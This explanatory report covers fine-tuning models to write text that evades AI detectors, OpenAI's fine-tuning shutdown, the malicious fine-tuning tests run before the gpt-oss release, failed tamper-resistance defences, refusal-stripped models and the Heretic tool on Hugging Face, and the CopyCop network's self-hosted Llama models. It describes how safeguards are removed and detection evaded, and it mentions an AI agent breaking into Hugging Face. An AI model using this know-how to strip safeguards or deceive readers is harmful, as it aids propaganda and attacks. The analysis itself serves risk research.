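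OpenAI lets approved customers keep their content out of its logs, under arrangements that include "Zero Data Retention". An anonymous propagandist is unlikely to get approval, but a company that sells a writing app might, and its users' texts would then be missing from the logs. OpenAI planned to begin rolling out a system called Private Safety Processing in September 2026, as part of an effort to strengthen safeguards while leaving these customers in control of their information.

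OpenAI keeps other evidence for longer. It stores training files until the customer deletes them, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, and it keeps the custom model until it retires the underlying model. Months later, the company could still inspect a suspect model's training data, generate new samples from the model and measure the probability it assigns to the disputed posts. Judging by the Canadian study's results for Llama, such probabilities are too weak to attribute a single tweet to a model, but they would be useful if a platform handed over several hundred posts from linked accounts.

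Once OpenAI finds a match, it can connect the text to an account and through that to a payment or an ID. If the account belongs to the maker of a writing app, that company has to identify the user. Opening the search to every teacher or platform would be awkward, because anyone could paste in a stranger's letter and learn whether the stranger had used ChatGPT to write it. Searching for matches and tracing accounts are therefore mainly useful in investigations that OpenAI runs itself or that a court orders.

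OpenAI can also switch off a custom model. Text the model has already produced remains, and an operator who kept the training file can use it to train another model elsewhere. The Canadian team trained Llama-3-8B on the same tweets for thirty cents.

### The closure

In May 2026 OpenAI told developers that it was winding down the service. The dates come from OpenAI's schedule of retirements.

| Date | What changes |
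|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that have never fine-tuned a model can no longer start |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that have not used a custom model in the past 60 days can no longer train one |
| 6 January 2027 | Nobody can start a new job |
| 14 January 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions shut down, along with every model fine-tuned from them |

A customer who trains GPT-4.1 on the last permitted day will have about a week to use the custom model, though OpenAI may sometimes agree to keep it running on dedicated capacity. An answer in the forum thread *Deprecation of fine tuned models, but still can't access newer ones?* (2026) gives an earlier removal date, 23 October 2026, for custom versions of GPT-4.1 nano.

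OpenAI's published schedule includes no reason for the closure, but the company gave one in an email to developers, quoted by Sawers (2026) in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*. OpenAI said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better. "Prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster," it wrote, and fewer uses required fine-tuning. The passages Sawers quotes do not mention misuse or evasive text.

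Some customers guessed at other motives. One wrote in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* that the closure might be a way to save money, and another wrote in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* that fine-tuning would have to wait until OpenAI had computing power to spare. The service had already been falling behind. In April 2026 OpenAI's documentation still listed no GPT-5 model as available for fine-tuning, so customers were training models a generation old.

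The official reason is convincing for a business like Indeed, which wanted shorter prompts and reliable explanations, but less convincing for style. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram still detected nearly all the fiction that much newer models wrote from prompts, so better models had not made fine-tuning unnecessary for that purpose. It is still useful to people who want prose that doesn't read like a chatbot's, whether or not their reasons are honest.

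From mid-January, the closure will stop people from writing evasive text with a custom GPT-4o, which none of OpenAI's checks did. Novelists and companies with a house style will lose their models at the same time, and OpenAI will no longer be able to see what these customers do. Sawers points out that anyone working with open models can still use LoRA and QLoRA. In the same article, Laurie Voss of Arize, which makes monitoring tools for AI systems, said that a few firms are training models more than ever, on their own GPU clusters, while everyone else has switched to prompts and tools. People who only wanted a better email assistant will probably switch to prompts and tools too. Those who care most about style have a reason to train an open-weight model, and if they do so on their own machine, nobody logs what it writes.

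### Where customers can still fine-tune

OpenAI's larger competitors have kept their fine-tuning services. According to Sawers, in May 2026 Google still offered fine-tuning of its Gemini models through its AI cloud platform, Vertex AI, and Amazon offered it for Anthropic's Claude through a similar platform, Bedrock. Both services are for business customers. Google and Amazon run the models themselves, so they can keep records, trace accounts and withdraw a custom model, as OpenAI can. With Claude, the host and the developer are different companies, and an investigation might need help from both.

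Microsoft has sold fine-tuning of OpenAI's models through its cloud business, Azure. In May 2026 it still documented a fine-tuning service on its Foundry platform. The service uses LoRA and requires an Azure subscription.

Microsoft's checks resemble OpenAI's. Microsoft scans the training data, and if it finds harmful content above a set severity, the job fails. It then tells the customer the type of harm, such as violence or self-harm, and charges nothing. After training, Microsoft tests the model for harmful answers before the customer can deploy it. These checks would be no more likely to block a file of tweets or short stories than OpenAI's were.

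Tinker and other hosts of open-weight models could run an auditing agent on every job for about a dollar each. But if they let customers download the finished weights, they can't log what the model writes or switch it off. They also have less to gain from strict rules than OpenAI had, because a customer they turn away can easily go elsewhere.

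## What OpenAI could control before releasing gpt-oss

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two chat models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. After that, it could not control them as it did the models it hosted. OpenAI wrote in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to get past refusals or to do harm, and that it would then be unable to add protections or revoke access.

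*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts the release of gpt-oss with OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. When outside testers found that the updated GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It can't replace the copies of gpt-oss-120b that people have already downloaded. By early 2026, people were downloading that model more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face alone.

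Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI could choose the training data, the safety training, the tests, the first users and the licence. It could also choose which versions to publish, if any, and it held back the base models. It can still stop offering its own copies or release a better model, but neither affects the copies people already have.

Copies of gpt-oss run on fairly ordinary equipment. The smaller model needs 16 gigabytes of memory, and the larger one fits on a single 80-gigabyte GPU. OpenAI trained both with methods similar to those behind ChatGPT and gave them a similar "personality", so detectors probably recognise their unmodified prose fairly easily. Someone who wanted text that evades detection would have a reason to fine-tune the models first.

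### A test of what the model could become

Developers usually test a model in the form they plan to release, which reveals little about what other people could turn it into. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI researchers trained it as an attacker might, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

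OpenAI's team imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, could collect specialised data and could spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. The team used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. After one round rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, its refusals fell to nearly zero and it kept its general abilities. For biology, the team also trained it to search the web and answer specialist questions, including some about mistakes in laboratory procedures. For cybersecurity, they used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver has to break into a test system and find a hidden piece of text.

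OpenAI compared the retrained gpt-oss mainly with o3, a reasoning model it had already judged to be below its "High" level of danger. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the other three. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, ran further tests, in which the retrained gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The retrained gpt-oss still did worse than human experts at troubleshooting laboratory procedures.

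After cybersecurity training, the model's scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. Without hints, it failed all five simulated attacks on computer networks. Most of its failures came from managing its time badly, struggling with its tools and giving up on promising approaches too soon, and had little to do with hacking itself.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High in either field. On most of the biology tests, some other open-weight model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues write that these results contributed to the decision to release. They retrained only their own model, so they probably underestimated the other models' abilities, which makes gpt-oss look somewhat riskier in the comparison than it was.

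### What the reviewers could and couldn't check

OpenAI asked three outside parties to review the method. One was METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its published account. METR says the approval process did not change its conclusions, though it removed a reference to an earlier draft of the paper at OpenAI's request. OpenAI considered only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 working days. METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

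METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR counted eight, plus one that it considered only partly addressed. In that one, METR had asked for clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share them. Outsiders can see that gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, but without the thresholds they have to trust OpenAI that o3 itself was safely below High.

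OpenAI's assumptions about the attacker also left out a likely route to misuse. METR notes that they excluded a case in which, for example, a biology start-up retrains the model at great expense and then publishes the new weights. Skilled people often share their altered models, so the average user can get hold of models that they lack the money or skill to make themselves.

Wallace and colleagues warn that if each developer asks only whether its model adds much to what is already available, a series of releases can each pass that test and together raise risk to a dangerous level. They recommend assessing absolute risk as well. They also acknowledge that their training data was limited and their tools simple, so a better-equipped attacker might get further.

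Still, OpenAI did more than its rivals. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported a test of this kind before release. Zvi Mowshowitz similarly wrote in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* that Meta and DeepSeek release models without visibly stopping to ask what malicious fine-tuning could do.

### Influence operations and writing style

The test did not cover influence operations or undetectable writing, neither of which is tracked under OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework. The framework tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. The team also left out self-improvement because they thought the model was far from dangerous in that area and that a little more training would not change that.

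The model card includes disinformation in a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. The unmodified gpt-oss-120b gave acceptable answers to 99.3% of the prompts in a category that combined abuse, disinformation and hate. That figure is a poor guide to how an altered copy would behave, because one round of training removed nearly all refusals in OpenAI's own experiment. A harmless-looking request for a tweet about a trade deal also would not have counted as unsafe.

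OpenAI could have cheaply tested for evasive text by fine-tuning gpt-oss on a few thousand human posts, as the Canadian team did with Llama, and running detectors on the output. The result would probably not have changed its decision. Llama-3-8B was already public and cost thirty cents to fine-tune, and GPTZero did no better than chance on the fine-tuned model's posts, so gpt-oss would have added little. The problem with judging each release by what it adds is that, by August 2025, no single developer could have made evasive text much harder to produce by keeping its model private.

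### Removing dangerous material from the training data

Developers can try to remove dangerous material from the data before pretraining, since a model can't easily repeat what it never learned. OpenAI filtered the data for gpt-oss, concentrating on hazardous biology, and cut several biology datasets by about half. To test whether this worked, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose data had not been cut in the same way. After both had been trained not to refuse, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict.

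Halving the data is a mild measure, however, because a model trained on half as many papers about a subject may still learn most of it. Stricter filtering has worked better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues greatly reduced a model's knowledge of biological threats with a filter that used less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model. The filter also discarded many harmless documents. Casper and colleagues cite this model among the few that have withstood thousands of steps of later fine-tuning (a step is one update of the weights, usually on a small batch of examples). O'Brien and Casper helped write both papers, so their citation is not an independent assessment.

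Even after filtering, O'Brien and colleagues' model could answer questions about biological threats when they gave it a text that contained the answer, such as a textbook or a scientific paper. Anyone running an open-weight model can connect it to a search engine to find such texts.

### Why the same method would probably fail for prose

The available evidence suggests that a developer could not filter out a model's ability to write like a person, but this is an inference, since no study seems to have tried it.

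A filter can remove papers about dangerous viruses from the training data because a classifier can learn to spot their subjects and vocabularies, and these papers make up a tiny part of the data. Almost everything people have written contains human-like prose, so filtering it out would leave the developer with only code, tables and the output of other models.

Filtering natural human writing out of the training data would also harm users far more than filtering out virology. A novelist or an accountant won't notice that a model knows no virology, but both want it to write natural sentences and understand theirs. Even filtering out only casual social media posts would make a model worse at understanding customers' complaints.

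The ability would also be easy to restore. In the Canadian study, 800 tweets were enough for most of the drop in detection, far less text than it would take to teach a model a science missing from its training. A model can also pick up an author's style from a few sample passages, as in Epoch AI's test, just as the filtered biology model could work from a textbook in its prompt.

The closest evidence comes from attempts to filter bad behaviour out of training data. Casper and colleagues conclude from several studies that removing whole scientific or engineering fields can produce lasting safeguards, but filtering for simpler tendencies, such as toxicity or complying with harmful requests, does not. A writing style seems much more like a tendency than a field of knowledge.

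Machine-written text in recent pretraining data may already be making base models easier to recognise, and a developer could deliberately add more. But Pangram still missed more than half the texts from Qwen3, the base model it flagged most often, and a user could later train the model on human writing.

### Training that resists later alteration

A developer can also try to train a model so that its safeguards survive fine-tuning. Researchers have proposed dozens of such defences. Some simulate an attack during training and teach the model to withstand it. Others disrupt the internal activity that leads to harmful answers.

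Casper and colleagues report that the inventors of these defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples, but that when other researchers attack the same models, the best resist only several hundred steps of fine-tuning. Even thousands of steps may take just minutes and cost tens of dollars.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison so far. It tested nine kinds of alteration on 21 open-weight models, including five versions of Llama 3 with added defences, and tried 40 settings for each combination of model and alteration. The team scored the altered models from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly they answered harmful requests, and ignored any alteration that lowered a model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by more than a tenth. Every model, including the five with added defences, scored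 above 0.74 after at least one kind of alteration. Most of the models were small, with 8 billion parameters or fewer, but the result leaves little reason to rely on any current defence.

Making a model more resistant to tampering is also worthwhile only up to a point. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, sets that point at the cost of training the same model from scratch, since nobody would pay more than that to remove a safeguard. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which would cost $4.2 million at $2 an hour. That is roughly a hundred thousand times the tens of dollars that altering the model costs now, so there is plenty of room for better defences against dangerous biological uses.

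OpenAI could do far less to prevent evasive text, because a user who wants it doesn't need gpt-oss. If gpt-oss resisted learning a new style, anyone could train Llama instead. Such resistance would also block novelists and firms that want a model to write in their own style. The defences that Hossain and colleagues tested try to stop harmful training and allow the rest, which would include training on somebody's old emails.

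### Releasing in stages

A developer can let a few people use a model before releasing it to everyone. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model. It held back the largest version for almost nine months, partly out of concern about machine-written fake news.

Casper and colleagues describe several ways to give people partial access:

- The developer can offer hosted fine-tuning first. It would then want to leave training files largely unrestricted, so that it could see what people will do once they have the weights.
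- It can publish most of the model and keep some layers on its own server. Every word then needs an exchange with the server, which slows the model down, and in tests on small models attackers could easily reconstruct a small hidden part.
- It can encrypt the weights so that they work only on inputs the developer has approved. Current methods can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, and gpt-oss-20b has 20.9 billion.

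Only a staged release looks practical for a model like gpt-oss. OpenAI still ran a large fine-tuning service in August 2025, so it could have offered the model there for a few months and checked whether customers' versions had become harder to detect. The results might have informed the decision to publish the weights. The trial would not have restrained anyone after publication, and a person who planned to deceive readers could have waited until then. There seem to be no published figures on how much misuse staged releases have prevented.

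### Licence terms

OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the model. Mowshowitz describes the licence as "essentially no restrictions". OpenAI also included a separate usage policy.

Stricter terms do affect some users. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, records that Meta's terms for Llama normally forbid military use and espionage. In November 2024 Meta made an exception for American government agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin. A company like Lockheed Martin has lawyers who read licences, and it could lose a great deal in court if it broke one.

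Someone who runs fake accounts has neither of these worries. To enforce a ban on deceptive text, the developer would have to notice the text, recognise it as machine-written, work out which model wrote it and find the person responsible. If the text evades detection, the developer can't recognise it as machine-written. Provenance tests like those of Nikolić and colleagues could help against a company that sells an app built on somebody else's weights, but not against someone running a model on a private computer. Nobody appears to have counted how often users break these licences.

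### What other developers do

The Future of Life Institute also compares how nine developers protect their safeguards from fine-tuning. The table shows these protections as of 3 June 2026, when the institute stopped collecting evidence.

| Developer | Leading model | Its weights | Other published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7 | Withheld | None listed |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | Withheld | gpt-oss |
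| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Withheld | Gemma |
| Meta | Muse Spark | Withheld | Llama |
| xAI | Grok 4.2 | Withheld | Grok 1 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Qwen 3.5 Max | Withheld | Smaller Qwen models |
| DeepSeek | V4 | Published | – |
| Z.ai | GLM-5 | Published | – |
| Mistral | Large 3 | Published | – |

The weights of Meta's leading model are no longer public. In the previous edition, from winter 2025, the Future of Life Institute listed Meta's leading model as Llama 4 Maverick, whose weights were public. Across the two editions, the institute recorded that all eight developers that had published weights lacked tamper-resistant safeguards. It rates hosted fine-tuning more favourably, on the grounds that the supplier's core protections stay in place. That is generous, given how easily the Stanford experiments removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals through OpenAI's own service.

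Some developers do little to train their models to refuse harmful requests, a safeguard that users could later remove. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or potentially dangerous biology tasks in tests by the non-profit SaferAI. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking tests.

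The index's nine developers do not include Moonshot AI and Amazon, which had the strongest Chinese and American open-weight models in December 2026. For evasive text, whether a developer has published any capable chat model matters more than what it does with its leading model. Anthropic is the only one of the nine for which the index lists no published weights, but withholding them does not limit what someone can do with a copy of Llama they have already downloaded.

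## Models without refusals on Hugging Face

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users of open-weight models lack the skill or incentive to remove the safeguards. On a model-sharing site that hardly matters, because one skilled person can retrain a model such as Llama and anyone else can download the altered version.

In July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models without refusals, according to Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026), an article on the website Transformer. Uploaders advertised some of the site's altered models for cyberattacks. In early October Hugging Face took down one of these, an altered version of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, but left similar ones up.

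### How many there are

Stokel-Walker gives no source or method for the figure of 6,500, beyond saying that these models had tags such as "abliterated". Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR story from May, gives a similar count of over 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024. Either number is about 0.2% of the site's public models, which ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) puts at 3.27 million in November.

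Uploaders choose the tags, so a count of tags misses any model whose uploader used other tags or none. It also misses copies on other sites and on private computers. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how well telltale words identify models without safeguards. On a test set in which half the models had safeguards, searching the descriptions for such words classified 74% correctly. A neural network that also considered which models and datasets each model came from classified nearly 99% correctly.

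With that method, Lin and colleagues found 11,598 models on Hugging Face by July 2025, but their broad definition includes some that never had safeguards to remove. These inflate the download figures. The models averaged 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total, and seven ordinary releases in the Mistral, GPT-Neo and GPT-J families account for 73 million of those. Without the seven, the average falls to about 9,200. Most of the models had far fewer downloads than that, and only 8% had passed 10,000.

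*Uncensored Open-weight Models*, by the security company 10a Labs (2026), counted only models that somebody had deliberately altered, along with their copies and some related datasets. The company's researchers searched for 55 terms in several languages, went through everything that 15 prolific uploaders had published, and had GPT-5 sort the 17,727 results. GPT-5 rejected 30% as irrelevant, which left 12,360 entries from January 2024 to early March 2026, including 3,471 newly altered models and 8,164 compressed copies. No human checked the sorting, so the total could be too high or too low. Still, it is nearly twice the July figure despite stopping four months earlier, so the tags probably miss many entries. An earlier survey, Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), drew on 8,608 entries.

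### From one alteration to thousands of copies

The people who alter models and the people who spread them are mostly different. 10a Labs found at least 1,055 accounts that had published altered models, 61% of them only once. Another group of about the same size compresses other people's models to run on cheaper machines. Storing a model with 8 billion parameters at four bits per parameter shrinks it from 16 gigabytes to about 4, small enough for an ordinary laptop. Altered models had an average of 2.4 compressed copies each, but the most popular uploader's 192 models had about 1,800 in total.

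Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen are the models most often modified, with roughly three in ten entries each, followed by Google's Gemma and the Mistral models with about one in ten each. Versions of Chinese models rose from 1% of new entries in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and have stayed near half since. 10a Labs attributes the rise to Qwen's general popularity, since most of the prolific uploaders it profiles still work mainly with Western models.

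Altering a model also became much easier in late 2025, when a free tool called Heretic automated the work. Uploaders published about 89 newly altered models a month before then and about 338 a month afterwards. The law firm Akerman reports that, by the developer's count, people have used Heretic to make over 3,500 models, with 13 million downloads in total.

The user therefore needs no training data, no programming and no money beyond the price of a computer. People without a suitable computer can pay a company to run the model for them. Venice.ai commissioned an altered Mistral model and sells access to an uncensored model for $0.20 per million input tokens.

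### The prose stays the same

There is no obvious reason why removing a model's refusals should make its prose sound more human. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at the American counterterrorism research centre NCITE, told NPR about the "bubbly persona" of some altered models, which responded enthusiastically to the idea of building a bomb. That is how chatbots write, and a detector that flags the original model's prose would probably flag this too. This is only an anecdote, but there seem to be no published detection rates for these models; Lin and colleagues tested them for refusals and harm.

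In those tests, 84 models without safeguards answered 69% of harmful requests, while 22 ordinary models answered 23%. For requests about political campaigning, the figures were 81% and 22%. Such models are useful to propagandists whose requests an ordinary chat model would refuse, and the CopyCop network uses them.

Some altered models probably sound different because their uploaders removed the refusals by fine-tuning on new text, such as fiction or role-play. Some of the most downloaded entries in Lin and colleagues' list, including the original Mistral 7B, are base models, and detectors often miss text from base models anyway.

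Models that people share expressly for human-like prose matter more for evasive text than models without refusals do, but nobody appears to have counted them. The surveys searched for words like "uncensored", which someone uploading a model trained to write like a novelist has no reason to use. There seems to be no public record of Hugging Face removing a model because its prose passes as human. The site's bans on malware and on breaking into computers would not cover such a model.

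### Hugging Face's rules and how it applies them

Hugging Face's content policy, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, forbids content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices", as well as attempts to generate malicious code. The company can remove content and suspend accounts, and uploaders can complain by email. The company can also act case by case on new risks that the listed categories don't clearly cover, but ConductAtlas points out that the policy sets no criteria for doing so.

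Much depends on the word "designed", because a model that answers every question will also answer questions about malware, even if its uploader did not make it for that purpose. The version of GLM-5.3 that Hugging Face removed in October was an easy case, because its name showed that it was for offensive hacking. Yet Stokel-Walker found another altered GLM-5.3 still on the site, described as "built for offensive cybersecurity", whose makers say they have tested it on writing ransomware. The uploader of the removed model also still had a second altered GLM-5.3 there, which refused only 7.5% of harmful requests in the uploader's own tests. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one and not the others.

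One possible reason is that nobody had reported the others. According to Lin and colleagues, Hugging Face acts on models without refusals only when users report them. Of the models they listed, 16.5% had a "not for all audiences" label, which warns visitors but leaves the model available.

The company acts faster when a breach is obvious. On 27 November a security researcher reported that five supposedly uncensored models carried hidden instructions or programs to attack their users' computers. Users had downloaded the models 2,428 times. Hugging Face had disabled all five by the next day. Faisal (2026) reported that day, in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, that a copy of one was still live on Ollama, another service for distributing models.

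Uploaders can also put a model behind a gate, which requires visitors to log in and request access or accept conditions. The second altered GLM-5.3 has one. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) describes five altered versions of an Olmo 2 model, which its author released behind a gate that approves every request automatically. The gate records who asked, but the author acknowledges that it "does not limit who can obtain the weights". Anyone who gets access to a gated model can also upload the file again without a gate.

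The author defends releasing the models by arguing that comparable ones are already public. That was true for nine of the ten parent models in the study. The author seems to have added the gate because nobody else had published an altered version of the tenth, Olmo.

### What a removal achieves

By the time Hugging Face removes a popular model, other accounts have usually compressed and republished it, and other sites may host it too. A third of the models that Lin and colleagues identified had spread to five other platforms. When the image-model site Civitai announced in 2025 that it would ban models of real people, users organised to save them and re-uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face, 404 Media reported.

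*From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of a 4chan community that shares fake nude images, found that 63% of the models members shared had disappeared from their original platform at least once but were still available elsewhere. The figure probably overstates how often models survive, because forum members share working links, and a model that vanished completely would not be in the sample. But it shows that deletion often fails, and the study concludes that platforms should put more effort into preventing publication.

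Screening uploads would be difficult. The 10a Labs search used carefully chosen terms but still returned about 5,400 irrelevant results, and an automatic ban based on those terms would have blocked them all. Uploaders would also soon stop using the terms.

Hugging Face could instead concentrate on the accounts that make the copies. Three accounts produced 52% of the compressed copies in the 10a Labs survey. But altered models were only 6% of one account's very large output, so closing it would mostly remove ordinary models. Another of the three, which made 936 copies, has since disappeared from the site along with its models. 10a Labs does not say who removed it, and reports that copies persist elsewhere but does not count them.

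Removing a model can still make it harder to find, and convenience seems to matter a lot. 10a Labs identified 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use models without refusals, and classed a quarter of the applications as openly malicious. The number of new applications began to climb in mid-2025, after Ollama had made such models easy to install but months before Heretic increased the supply. If developers mostly use whatever is easiest to install, removing a model from the places where it is easiest to get would probably deter some of them.

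The original GLM-5.3 is nearly as permissive as the altered versions. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues used simple techniques to get past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, as they report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026). They work for Anthropic, which sells competing models, but Z.ai itself conceded before publishing the weights that it would not be able to control how people modified them, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

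### The argument over hosting

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could strip a model's safeguards themselves, but objects to offering already stripped models to everyone, which makes Hugging Face "a natural magnet for the bad guys". George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, called the altered models "certainly problematic". Catherine Flick, a professor who works on ethics and games technology, thinks that the possible benefits don't outweigh the risks and that whoever releases such a model loses control of it, according to a Taiwanese report on the Transformer article, *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026).

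Woodward's point is strongest for people who would misuse a ready-made model but would never make one. Heretic has probably made that group smaller, since its process can take a few minutes. Noam Schwartz of the AI security company Alice told NPR that a $400 laptop is enough. The largest models need far more powerful machines, so a ready-made version of those still saves a lot of trouble.

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed Heretic, describes a model without refusals as an "answering machine" and says that criminals use AI because it is a tool, like a search engine. Weidmann worries more that a handful of companies decide what everyone may ask, and told NPR that if only powerful people have unrestricted models, that will "lock in power structure forever". Weidmann is working to keep Heretic available in case platforms start removing altered models. Some critics also see legitimate uses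 for these models. Schwartz mentions cybersecurity research, Hunter suggests that police could simulate terrorist plots, and Woodward agrees that security professionals can use them to investigate vulnerabilities.

Hugging Face has its own reason to sympathise with people who want models without refusals. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into its systems, as Fortune (2026) reported. The company first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but this "did not work", according to *Be Ready Before the Attack*, a post on its blog (Boudier, 2026). The models' safeguards interfered, Axios reported, and the company turned to Z.ai's GLM-5.2. This is a good argument for letting defenders run open-weight models on their own machines, but a weaker one for hosting altered models, because GLM-5.2 worked without being altered.

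Andrew Arditi, whose 2024 research helped explain how models refuse, told Transformer that he felt "a bit torn". He wants something between a model that its developer fully controls and one with almost no restrictions, so that users could customise a model without removing all its safeguards. For open weights, that would require safeguards that survive further changes to the model, and none of those compared in TamperBench reliably did.

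## The CopyCop propaganda network and its self-hosted Llama models

CopyCop is a Russian propaganda network that publishes machine-written articles on websites posing as local newspapers. It very likely started with OpenAI's models and now seems to use altered versions of Meta's Llama on its own servers, where no supplier can refuse a request or close an account. Researchers still recognised many of the articles as machine-written because the published text included the models' messages to the operators.

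John Mark Dougan, a former Florida sheriff's deputy who fled to Russia in 2016, very likely runs the websites. Analysts use the names CopyCop and Storm-1516 loosely, but CopyCop usually means the websites and Storm-1516 the wider operation, which also makes fake videos and spreads them through influencers.

### The early articles

Researchers at Clemson University found the first CopyCop websites. *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024), a report by Recorded Future, which sells threat monitoring, describes twelve of them, including the Miami Chronicle. By March 2024 the network had published more than 19,000 articles, apparently on an automatic hourly schedule. Most were rewrites of stories from real outlets, including Fox News, Al Jazeera and the French newspaper La Croix.

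The operators left some of their prompts in the text. More than 90 articles on one British-themed site contained an instruction to rewrite the story "taking a conservative stance against the liberal policies of the Macron administration". An article in the Miami Chronicle ended with a note that the summary had a conservative tone, "as requested by the user". These leftovers show that a chat model rewrote the articles, but not which one, because the same prompts would have worked on any chat model. Recorded Future thought it was very likely an OpenAI model, citing "many additional markers".

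Cost hardly explains why the network later moved to self-hosted Llama models. At about 1,000 tokens each, 19,000 articles come to 19 million tokens, which would cost $285 even at the $15 per million that OpenAI charged for output from a fine-tuned GPT-4o.

Dougan gave a different reason at a round table in Moscow in January 2025. He complained that no existing model was very good at amplifying Russian news, and said developers should train models without Western bias. Trouble with access may also have played a part. *American creating deepfakes targeting Harris works with Russian intel, documents show* (Dissent, 2024) excerpts a Washington Post article in which Catherine Belton reported that an officer of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, had funded Dougan. Some of the payments came after his websites began to have access problems. If the websites had lost access to Western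 AI services, supplier controls did force the network off those services, and the GRU paid for a replacement.

### Evidence for a private server

Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) concludes that the network very likely uses its own servers to run models that do not refuse requests, probably based on Llama 3. It adds that the Washington Post and the US Treasury have both said the GRU paid for Dougan's AI servers. The company's own evidence comes from several sources, none of which would be enough on its own.

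One CopyCop article from February 2025, on a site aimed at Houston, included a message from a model that it could not visit websites and would rely on its "knowledge cutoff of January 2023". Another included a request for clearer instructions about JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data. A chat model evidently wrote these articles, and a program probably published them before anyone had read them. The messages don't show whose computer the model ran on.

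In March 2025 a domain linked to Dougan displayed a login page for Open WebUI, a chat interface that people often use with models on their own machines. Recorded Future made the link because the domain shared a server in Russia with his personal projects and earlier CopyCop sites. The page shows that somebody had set up the interface, but it does not show which model it used or whether that model wrote any articles.

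Dougan also showed some of his code to a French television crew. The footage includes a script with a command to restart Ollama, a program for running models locally. In a June 2025 interview with French media that is no longer available, he said he did not rely on commercial AI services. This is good evidence that he was running models himself, although as a propagandist talking to journalists he had reasons to exaggerate.

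At the Moscow round table, Dougan said that he had asked the state news agency TASS for articles to fine-tune Western models on, and mentioned an "uncensored" Llama. His remarks show what he wanted to do, but not that TASS agreed, that he trained a model, or that the websites used it. If he trained one on thousands of TASS reports, it might also have lost some of its chatbot style, as the models trained on tweets did, but there seem to be no published detection rates for the network's articles.

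All this makes it very likely that Dougan ran models on his own equipment. It takes a further inference, though a reasonable one, to conclude that those models wrote CopyCop's articles.

### Which Llama?

Recorded Future is less sure about the exact model, and its account is inconsistent. In its summary of findings, it names two altered versions of Llama-3-8B that are "likely being used". In the detailed section, it says the closest match is a version of Llama-3.1-8B, a later model, and that the network is "potentially" using one of the two. But the names of both candidates, dolphin-2.9-llama3-8b and Llama-3-8B-Lexi-Uncensored, suggest that they are based on the original Llama 3.

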